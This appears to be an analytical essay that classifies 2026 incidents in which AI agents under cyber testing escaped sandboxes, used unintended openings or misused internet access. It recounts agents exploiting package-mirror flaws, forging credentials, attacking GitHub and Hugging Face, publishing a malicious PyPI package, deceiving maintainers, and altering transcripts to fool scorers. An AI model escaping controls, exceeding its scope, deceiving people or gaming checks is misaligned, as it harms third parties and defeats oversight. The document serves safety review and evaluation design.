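"Loss of control" has the widest range of meanings of the five. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An agent that surprises its testers in any of the four cases may meet that standard. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Even the second agent might not qualify under that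 definition, because staff could find the bill for the server and shut it down.

The safety report also separates passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or face competitive pressure. In the active kind, the systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Only the active kind is very relevant to escape from a test.

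*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions, found no workable consensus, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The scale is useful for ranking incidents, but the break-in at the shop would be a deviation, and a public statement calling it a "loss of control" would suggest something far worse.

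The table uses a narrower idea. METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, defines a "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

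The best argument for this definition is that every other remedy depends on someone being able to stop the agent. A tester can fix a broken barrier or compensate a shop, but only if the agent has stopped. But the definition leaves out almost everything that happens in tests. In the shop case, staff could have stopped the agent at any time, and the customer still lost the order.

### Intended, reachable and authorised

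Reviewers can clear up some of the confusion by comparing three sets of acts. An act is something the agent might do, such as opening a file or logging in to a website.

- D contains the acts that the designers meant their technical controls to let through.
- R contains the acts that those controls in fact let through, as they stood when the agent acted.
- A contains the acts that the agent had authorisation to perform.

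Take any act x that the agent carried out. In the notation below, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", ∩ means "in both sets", and \ means "but not in". There are then three classes of problem:

- Escape: x ∉ R. The controls did not let the act through, and the agent got past them.
- Use of an unintended opening: x ∈ R \ D. The controls let the act through, but the designers had not meant them to.
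- Misuse of granted access: x ∈ (R ∩ D) \ A. The designers deliberately left the route open, but the agent had no permission to use it for this.

An act in all three sets is ordinary permitted use. Every act therefore falls into exactly one of four categories. The host case is an escape, the manual case is an unintended opening, and the shop and second-agent cases are misuse of granted access.

The definition of R must exclude anything the agent could do only by defeating a control. Otherwise, every act the agent managed to perform would have been "reachable" and nothing would be an escape. Only the tester's controls count here. The shop's password is a barrier, but it exists to keep strangers out of the shop. When the agent used the leaked password, it intruded into the shop but did not get past anything that held it in.

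An act x is a scope violation if it is outside the set A of authorised acts (x ∉ A), which is a separate check. Misuse of granted access is always a violation by definition. An escape usually is too, but the agents in SandboxEscapeBench knew that breaking out was their task, so their escapes were authorised. Using an unintended opening can be a violation, as it was in the manual case, because the scope statement confined the agent to the range.

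Ying and colleagues use a similar subtraction, calling an action unsafe if the agent can execute it but is not authorised to (R \ A in the notation above). This groups unintended openings with misuse of granted access, because the formula has no term for what the designers intended. Adding D separates configuration mistakes from deliberate decisions, which need different repairs. Raftari distinguishes agents that defeated a boundary from agents that came upon live access by mistake, and refuses to call both a "sandbox escape". A test with a deliberately open network also needs a class for agents that misuse access they were meant to have.

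Some events will be hard to classify as an escape or an unintended opening, because a flawed barrier and a missing one can look alike afterwards. A workable rule is to ask whether an ordinary request would have succeeded. If so, no barrier was in force for that act, and the agent used an opening. If the system would have refused until the agent exploited a flaw or guessed a password, the agent escaped, however weak the barrier was.

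### When the whole internet is open

Now suppose the testers deliberately leave the entire internet open. Let N be the set of all acts the agent could perform over the network. The designers meant to allow all of these acts, so D contains all of N. If staff configured the system as intended, R also contains all of N.

A network escape is an act in N that is not in R, and there are no such acts. The network also can't have an unintended opening, because everything in N is in D. The only remaining question about a network act is whether it is in A. An agent in this test could attack a thousand companies without a network escape. It would be true to say that no network escape occurred, but only because of the configuration, and the public would learn nothing from it about how the agent behaved.

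A tester can open the network and still keep the host closed. If the virtual machine keeps the agent off the host, some actions on the host are outside R, and taking one is an escape. AISI's finding that none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox is therefore informative, because they could have tried.

SandboxEscapeBench also let its agents contact the internet and tested only the boundary between the container and the host. In updated results, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, broke out at least once in every scenario. This shows that host escapes are still a practical concern when the network is open. The researchers had planted a known weakness in each scenario, so the results don't show that the model could break out of every container.

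The result for the network holds only if every address is open. If staff block even one address, such as the scoring server, an agent that gets past the block has escaped.

A test with deliberately open access should use different definitions for different parts of the system. The control definition works for the host and for any address that staff have blocked. The permission definition has to cover the rest of the network, because no other boundary exists there. Testers should record effects as a measure of severity, and check separately for loss of control by confirming that no agent is still running. The word "escape" is best kept for defeating a control, since most readers will picture a barrier when they hear it. But a tester who reports no escape should also say whether there were scope violations.

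### What a sandbox can and cannot do

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examines the limits of the barriers. He wrote the essay mainly to assess other people's arguments about AI safety. In a passage that Willison quoted, he discusses the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another on the package mirror. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but instructions in the messages changed what their recipients did. Green argues that if email or shared documents replaced the mirror, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one system to the next.

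Even if each agent's separate sandbox had confined its commands perfectly, the agents would still have influenced one another through a service they all had permission to use. This is Lampson's storage channel, but it is harder to manage because the agent leaving instructions doesn't need a waiting accomplice. Lampson imagined a program leaking data to an owner who was already expecting it, whereas an agent's instructions can persuade whichever agent reads them next.

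Green also reports that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Blocking ordinary web traffic does not contain an agent if a supporting service stays open and can carry other messages.

Sandboxes can also fail to protect the host. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits after GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, repeatedly broke out of virtual machines. It concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because it offers too many places to attack. Sandboxes are still useful, but this is a reason to build stronger ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure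 is and how much damage it could do. A good sandbox limits the damage even when the likelihood is unknown.

Sandboxes work best where staff can express a permission as a list of files, addresses or credentials. A fixed list of download sites would have put the shop out of the agent's reach. Sandboxes work badly when permitted and forbidden acts use the same route. For example, an agent can download software and contact the people who maintain it through the same site. If the test requires the agent to post there, a list of addresses can't separate an honest bug report from a deceptive one, so a person or another monitoring system has to read each post before the agent sends it.

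## Judging a test where internet access was granted on purpose

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a July 2026 test comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

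### What the agents did

AISI singles out four kinds of behaviour: an attempted supply-chain attack, attempts to deceive real people, instructions planted for other AI systems, and cooperation between agents that were supposed to work separately. The first three come mostly from one long run by Mythos 5.

In that run, the agent searched GitHub for words related to the range and found a small open-source project unrelated to the test. It decided that compromising the project could help it reach its target. *AI Safety* (2026) attributes the mistake to a similarity between the project's name and the simulated target's. AISI's later study of the run, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), points out that the resemblance was not evidence of a connection, because the agent had searched for projects that matched the range's theme.

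GitHub immediately suspended the first two accounts the agent opened, but not the third. The agent used it to submit a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) that contained malicious code and looked like a fix for a crash. Another account, posing as a different person, endorsed the change. The agent also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers. In a bug report, it hid instructions meant for any AI coding assistant that might read the page. It left a fake automated message telling the next agent that the project had approved the change.

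One outsider who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated container. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on AISI's technical report, the agent briefly had full control inside that container. It explored the container, tried to keep its access and watched for GitHub credentials, but got none. AISI found no evidence that it got any further.

When a user warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it. It edited the request's history to make the code look like a leftover from development, then had its second account vouch for that explanation. According to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram from the technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look independent. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI's timeline of the run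 covers 34.5 hours.

The agents cooperated through accounts and instructions that one agent left on GitHub for later ones, and through public offers to work together on the challenge. Chaos Labs reports that in a separate run, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories and 33 software releases on GitHub.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two less dramatic actions. In the first, OpenAI says, the model picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and used it to check whether a machine on the range was contacting GitHub. In the same action, it tried workarounds for account recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services, including tunnelling services, which make a private machine reachable from the internet. In the second, the model used a tunnel to try to expose a server in its own environment that held attack code for software on the range. The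 set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

### How AISI found the activity and stopped it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day and briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, after working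 with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

AISI responded quickly but was slow to detect the unsanctioned activity, which had started on 25 July. A stranger had publicly identified the malware before AISI shut the run down. The traffic's unusual route triggered AISI's alarm. An agent that made the same attack over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer, because nobody was watching the runs live.

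AISI says its investigation found no real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect "in contained circumstances". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions "impacted real people and organizations". These statements are compatible, because volunteers had to deal with deceptive messages and GitHub had to clean up, even if nobody suffered lasting damage. But the absence of harm is weak evidence that the test was safe. AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

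### A security incident without an escape

AISI called the event a serious security incident but said it was not a sandbox escape. It was a security incident because agents on AISI's machines attacked outsiders, and it would have been one no matter how they had reached the internet. The agents had not escaped, because AISI had put no barrier between them and the internet. AISI's technical report, in a passage Willison quotes, describes internet access as "a deliberate part of AISI's evaluation configuration".

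In the previous section's terms, the 19 actions were misuse of granted access. This holds even though the agent used Tor to get past restrictions, because those restrictions were GitHub's and were not there to contain AISI's agents. The agent also gained control inside a container, but the container belonged to a stranger, so the agent had entered someone else's sandbox rather than escaped its own.

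GPT-5.6 Sol's tunnel is harder to classify. Mythos 5 wrote in its running summary, which Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce, that its machine accepted no connections from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol's machine may have had the same settings. If AISI had blocked incoming connections on purpose, a tunnel that let outsiders in would have been an attempt to get around a barrier, and so an attempted escape. If the block was only a side effect of how the network shared its address, there was no barrier to get around. AISI's verdict implies that the block was a side effect.

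The verdict also depends on what AISI means by a sandbox. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* described a sandbox as an environment that limits a model's access to external systems, so that evaluators can observe the model "while avoiding real-world harm". The incident report describes the sandbox as the barrier between the test and AISI's other internal systems. The July configuration was a sandbox only in this second sense. No agent escaped it, but it was meant to protect AISI, not the public.

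AISI also observed that no agent attacked the institute's own systems, although agents often explore their environment to see what they can reach. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because an agent looking for another way into the range had the whole internet open to it and little to gain from breaking into AISI's infrastructure.

The agents also had instructions to leave some nearby machines alone. Mythos 5's summary lists its own network, a support network and a logging server marked "DO NOT TOUCH" as out of scope. AISI saw no attacks on these, but it saw 19 unsanctioned actions on the public internet, where the agents had no explicit limits. The July test did not vary the instructions, so it can't show whether they caused the difference. The experiment in which one added sentence sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks suggests they may have, but the agents may also have had no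 use for the nearby machines.

### What made an action unsanctioned

AISI describes the 19 cases as actions "beyond the scope of the testing parameters", and Anthropic defines unsanctioned actions as those that went beyond the evaluation's intended scope. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither would help a reviewer decide a new case. OpenAI is more specific. By its account, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions counted as unsanctioned because the model had used real accounts and services that lay beyond the edge of the range, and because the task did not require this. As a test, this has three conditions:

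1. The action involves a real external account or service.
2. That account or service is outside the range's network boundary.
3. The agent does not need the action to complete the task.

The first two conditions are nearly the same in practice because the targets on the range were simulated and the services outside it were real. Neither distinguishes an attack from an ordinary download, which also uses a real service outside the range. The judgment therefore depends almost entirely on the third condition, which has problems.

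If "need" means strict necessity, the test is too harsh. The agents' machines came with a standard set of hacking tools, so an agent could often have managed without any particular download. A download that only saved it an hour would then count as unsanctioned, even though AISI had opened the internet for such downloads.

The condition can also be too lenient. If the range had no solution within scope, deceiving a maintainer might have been necessary, and the test would no longer count it as unsanctioned. Whether a stranger has been wronged should not depend on whether the testers built a solvable exercise. The test still gives the right result for July, because the agents who believed that no such solution existed were mistaken.

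A better third condition is that the action falls outside the testers' purpose in opening the connection. AISI opened it to let agents download tools required for their task. Under this condition, a convenient but unnecessary download is acceptable, but an attack on a maintainer is not, even if it was the only way to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions and the attacks by Mythos 5 still count as unsanctioned.

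OpenAI also mentions that the second action put attack code on the public internet. This is best treated as a measure of seriousness. An action can be unsanctioned without it, since AISI also counted the first action as unsanctioned, and OpenAI reports no such code there.

### What the prompt said about the internet

The agents' written instructions did not state this purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues print the general instructions from the incident, which tell the agent that it is a cybersecurity expert in a capture-the-flag competition, that it has a machine with standard tools, and that it should try different methods if the first one fails. The closest thing to a rule on internet use in these instructions is "Install additional packages if needed". The task prompt listed three networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but it had no rule on internet use.

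This arguably left the agents some latitude. The prompt listed permitted targets and forbidden ones, but the public internet was on neither list, so its status was left open. The instruction to install packages implied that going online was acceptable. The agents were also playing attackers, and real attackers use whatever they can find.

The argument on the other side is stronger. Permission to attack three networks does not cover a fourth, and a professional tester would not read a client's list of targets as if it did. Permission to install a package also does not cover inventing a person to endorse one's code. Most importantly, even an explicit instruction from AISI could not have authorised deceiving a maintainer who had never agreed to take part, so the prompt's silence on the matter can't have authorised it either.

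The gap in the prompt therefore matters only for acts that AISI had the power to permit, such as browsing public pages or registering on a site that allows automated users. An agent could reasonably have been unsure whether those acts were allowed.

### A ladder of acts

The table applies the test to five acts, ordered from most ordinary to most intrusive. All five meet the first two conditions, so the verdict depends on which version of the third condition a reviewer uses.

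| Act | Necessary for the task? | Within the purpose of downloading tools? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading a tool | Sometimes | Yes | Sanctioned |
| Reading a public repository | Rarely | Yes, if the agent is looking for a tool or learning to use one | Usually sanctioned |
| Opening an account | No, as far as is known | Only if a download requires it | Disputable |
| Reusing a leaked token | No | No | Unsanctioned |
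| Writing to a maintainer | No | No | Unsanctioned |

The purpose matters because an agent may read a project's repository to learn how a tool works or to pick a victim, and the requests may look identical in a network log. Järviniemi and colleagues offer one possible dividing line. They built simulated versions of the supply-chain attack and split it into stages, starting with the investigation of a third party. They treat the first two stages as having no effects outside the test's scope, and count such effects once the agent creates a fake identity.

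That threshold is sensible for recording harm to outsiders, because reading a public page doesn't harm them, but it is too late for stopping a run. An agent that starts researching a project's maintainers has probably stopped looking for a tool. A monitor that flagged this in July could have given AISI a chance to step in before anyone received a message.

Reasonable reviewers are most likely to disagree about opening an account. Some sites require registration before a download, and AISI could have allowed the agent to register where the site's terms permitted it. A reviewer would want to know what the account was for, whether the agent gave a false identity, and whether the site accepted automated users. None of the answers favours Mythos 5. It opened accounts to pose as a contributor, and opened a third after GitHub had suspended the first two.

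GPT-5.6 Sol's registrations with network services are harder to judge. A reviewer who read "tools" broadly could count a tunnelling service as one and argue that signing up served the purpose. But AISI had allowed the agent to download tools, and renting a service that runs on someone else's machines goes further than that. OpenAI's account lists the registrations as part of an unsanctioned action. That action also included the reused token, so it is hard to know what AISI would have decided about the registrations alone.

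Using the token is a clearer case, although two facts make it less serious. Another agent had left the token in public, apparently during the same evaluation, so GPT-5.6 Sol may not have taken anything from an outsider. Capture-the-flag tasks are also designed to measure skills such as using carelessly exposed credentials. If the token had opened a machine on the range, using it would have been a legitimate way to solve the task. Using it was unsanctioned, wherever the agent found it, because it gave access to a real GitHub account.

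On the top rung, the test applies the same label, "unsanctioned", to very different acts. An honest question to a maintainer about a bug falls outside the purpose of downloading tools, and so does an email under a false name with malicious code attached. The question takes a few minutes of the maintainer's time, while the email is an attack that no reading of the prompt would permit. Unsanctioned acts therefore need a separate severity rating, and AISI did assess each event's potential to cause real-world harm.

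Disagreement about the middle of the ladder could change how many actions belong on the list, but it would not change the main finding, because the supply-chain attack involved false identities, malicious code and pressure on a real person.

### Whether the result was surprising

Willison was not surprised by the attacks, because AISI had run the agents with an open network and no classifiers. On this view, the incident shows more about AISI's test setup than about the models.

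In its report, published the day before, AISI accepts that the design of the evaluation enabled the behaviour to some degree. But it maintains that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

That reply deals with the faulty prompts, but Willison's complaint was about the open network and the missing filters, which the correctly instructed runs had too. The better evidence against him is that most of the 122 runs, including all 44 by the five remaining models, proceeded as intended under the same permissive conditions. The set-up alone was therefore not enough to produce the attacks, though some of those five models may have been less able to carry one out. AISI's later simulations also found large differences between models given similar tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and two other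 models never did, though the others did not always hold back out of reluctance to do harm.

A narrower version of Willison's point still holds. A tester can have good reason to prevent an attack without expecting one in every run, and AISI had a recent warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned activity, it reported in a post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is far less serious than attacking a stranger, but it showed that agents in these tests did not reliably keep to the intended route. Some misuse of an open connection was therefore foreseeable, though not a day and a half of fake reviewers and cover stories. AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

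An agent that exceeds its permission commits a scope violation even if the tester predicted it would, though the tester then bears more of the responsibility. AISI has since accepted the practical side of the criticism, writing in October that evaluation environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

So far, the detailed accounts come from AISI and the two companies whose models took the actions. In August, AISI announced plans for an independent review by METR, and by late October it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. METR had not published a review by early December 2026.

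## Judging tests where access was opened by mistake or by force

AISI opened its network on purpose, so its agents could at worst misuse access they already had there. In most of the other incidents of 2026, the testers meant to keep the network closed. A reviewer of such a case has to establish whether the agent had to get past a working control, and the answer can change from one stage of an incident to the next. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery, writing about that summer's incidents, warned against confusing out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape. OpenAI's agents did both and also used openings that nobody had planned.

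### OpenAI in May: notes, borrowed tokens and a first escape

OpenAI gave each run its own container. Besides using the package mirror, agents in some runs could read the web through a cache with centrally enforced controls. The account in OpenAI's technical report starts with training runs in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the mirror fetch outside material for it. This attempted escape failed but happened to leave a file on the mirror. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the mirror was working as a message board.

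The board is hard to classify, but the notes on it are better described as use of an unintended opening than as misuse of granted access. Agents needed no exploit to write them, only the shared credential that OpenAI had issued. However, the classification depends on what the designers meant to allow, and they meant the credential to be used for packages and the runs to stay separate. Later events support this reading. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could send to the mirror. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. Removing one credential did not fix the underlying weakness, which was a service that many runs could write to.

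OpenAI had allowed some agents to use the web. On 13 May, one of them guessed that Hugging Face might hold the file it needed, and searched there with a user's publicly exposed access token. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one agent set up a small web relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that these acts were connected to the July attack.

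Here OpenAI had opened the route, and the agents used it with strangers' credentials, so this was misuse of granted access, like the reuse of a leaked token in AISI's test. But if OpenAI meant the web cache only for reading pages, creating a repository through it would also count as use of an unintended opening. OpenAI describes the cache as a way to access internet content, which doesn't settle whether it was meant only for reading.

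The first successful escape also happened in May. By the 26th, agents had exploited a flaw in the mirror to get internet access, partly using information from the message board. An internal team noticed message board activity and disallowed internet access around the same time.

### The takeover of the mirror in June

The next escape happened during ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. On 26 June, agents exploited another flaw in the mirror to upgrade their ordinary credential to an administrator's. One agent created a permanent user account, and others installed scripts that let them run commands on the mirror.

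Under the control definition this was an escape, even though the agents had not necessarily left OpenAI's systems at this point. They exploited a flaw to get administrator's powers, which they could not have got from the mirror through an ordinary request.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using the mirror as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents crashed the mirror on 4 July, and only the investigation that followed uncovered the administrator-level takeover. OpenAI took the mirror offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

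OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using a software service as a route into the network. A written stop condition that made this alone enough to halt a run would have spared them a judgement call. We can't know whether halting that run would have prevented the later attack, since OpenAI launched new runs in July.

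### July: the internet, Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems

On 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw in the mirror. The clearest escape of the series came the next day, from the agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. After OpenAI's network controls blocked its ordinary request to go online, the agent got around them through the mirror.

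Once online, agents looked for material about their tasks and suspected that Hugging Face had it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and posted them on the message board. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers return some of their own files, including credentials for internal systems. Later that day, agents ran their own commands on those servers. Within 13 hours, they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

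One agent also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Other agents then used the application as a base to relay traffic and launch attacks. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

The barriers that Hugging Face and Modal's customer had set up do not affect the classification, because they were not meant to contain OpenAI's agents. But agents could attack Hugging Face from these runs only because they had defeated OpenAI's controls, so the attack counts as part of the escape. It was also a scope violation. Neither label shows how serious the attack was, since taking over production servers falls into the same class as reading a project's public bug-tracking page, which agents had done with their new access on 8 July.

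Some agents' attacks on OpenAI itself were also escapes. Starting on 9 July, an agent in one run replaced a trusted software image in the mirror's store with its own version, trying to get the target machine in its task to load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw to break out of one of the mirror's containers and take control of the machine it ran on, then moved through the connected systems.

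In a separate run on the same day, agents powered by another internal model found a signing key and code for forging credentials, which earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's store that anyone on the network could read. Reading them required no exploit, so the agents were using an unintended opening. They then escaped by using the key to forge an administrator's credential, without which the mirror would have rejected them. A reviewer who gave the whole run a single classification would leave out either the unintended opening or the escape.

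Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Activity on 19 July triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the attack, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

### What METR and Redwood's investigation adds

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained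 to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at roughly $400,000.

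The investigators worked under considerable limits. OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the events in May, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They couldn't run the persistent model, which OpenAI had locked away.

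Six days was also far too little time for three people to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators took some time to notice errors these agents made, and they expect that others remain. The report is therefore stronger on the overall pattern, which is recorded in tens of thousands of messages, than on why particular agents acted as they did. It can't corroborate the events of May, for which OpenAI remains the main source.

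The instructions are the most useful evidence for judging a breach, because they limited each agent to one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined anyway. This case has none of the ambiguity about permission that AISI's prompt created, so all 700 agents committed scope violations.

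A report that "700 agents escaped" would claim more than the evidence shows, because the figure counts every agent that took part in the attack. An agent that ran an exploit posted by another agent did escape, since it got past a control that would have refused an ordinary request. If an agent only read a stolen file that another had posted on the board, the controls let that request through, so it used an unintended opening. Nobody has published a breakdown of how each agent took part.

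The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. Using automated analysis, the investigators found both motives in most of a sample of 100 agents.

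The attempts to fool the scorer also show that transcripts can be unreliable. Some agents broke out of their containers and altered the software that carries out their commands, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The ones they saw were small and obvious tests, but reviewers rely on transcripts to decide whether an agent escaped, and agents that have escaped may be able to change them. A network log that the agent can't reach is a useful second record.

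According to both reports, the tasks were also partly to blame. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of them probably can't be solved with the specified weakness. A solvability check is meant to catch this problem, which was on a much larger scale here than in AISI's test. It helps explain why the agents looked for another way.

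Instructions seem to have mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software of Codex, its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. With this setup, the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions alone contributed.

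### Three companies' models in Irregular's environment

By contrast, in the incidents at the testing company Irregular, the internet connection was already open, so the models did not have to defeat any control to get online.

Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Each incident involved a different fictional scenario, but in all three the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

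In the first case, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and attacked it. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

The second incident began with a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new developers to install a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 decided to create the package with malicious code inside and publish it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but eventually found an email provider that did not require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company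 that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application using basic techniques.

In all three cases, the model used an unintended opening. Anthropic contrasts its models, which went online "via an open path", with OpenAI's, which exploited a flaw to get out. The PyPI episode was difficult for Mythos 5 but was not an escape, because every obstacle it met belonged to an email provider, a phone service or the registry, and none was there to contain it.

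Irregular says it made the internet access available unintentionally, and Anthropic says neither company knew about it, so both accounts support the same classification. If Irregular had deliberately enabled access while Anthropic assumed it was off, the two companies would have intended different things. Someone might suspect this because Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the companies, and Irregular argues that tests sometimes need internet access to be realistic.

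These were also scope violations, although this is less obvious than at OpenAI because no prompt told the models to leave other systems alone. The testers had meant to confine the attacks to simulated machines and had no power to authorise attacks on real companies. The faulty prompts do give the models an excuse that OpenAI's agents lacked. The three Anthropic models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, which matters for judging the models but does not change how the acts are classified.

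Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope. That may be too optimistic, because in the later experiment with GPT-6 Astra, an explicit limit greatly reduced attacks on outsiders but did not eliminate them. Anthropic announced in September that METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

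OpenAI's incident at Irregular closely resembles Anthropic's first. Both involved a false statement about internet access and a target name that matched a real domain. According to OpenAI's August account, the model exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI says this involved no "sophisticated sandbox escape", and in fact it involved no escape of any kind.

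Less is public about Meta's case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its model exploited a weakness in a third party's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. It also cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal systems. Meta's quoted statement doesn't cover what the prompt told the model, so a reviewer can classify the case but can't tell how clearly Meta or Irregular had set the limits. On Meta's account, the model had internet access from the start, though Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote in a letter to Meta that it had "gained unauthorized internet access", which could easily be read as a break-out.

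### Irregular's post-mortem

In findings published in mid-August, Irregular traced all its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, the one with the malicious employee. Its engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed the real domain, which was not widely known. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, usually hundreds of turns into the simulation. One model went to another website with a similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

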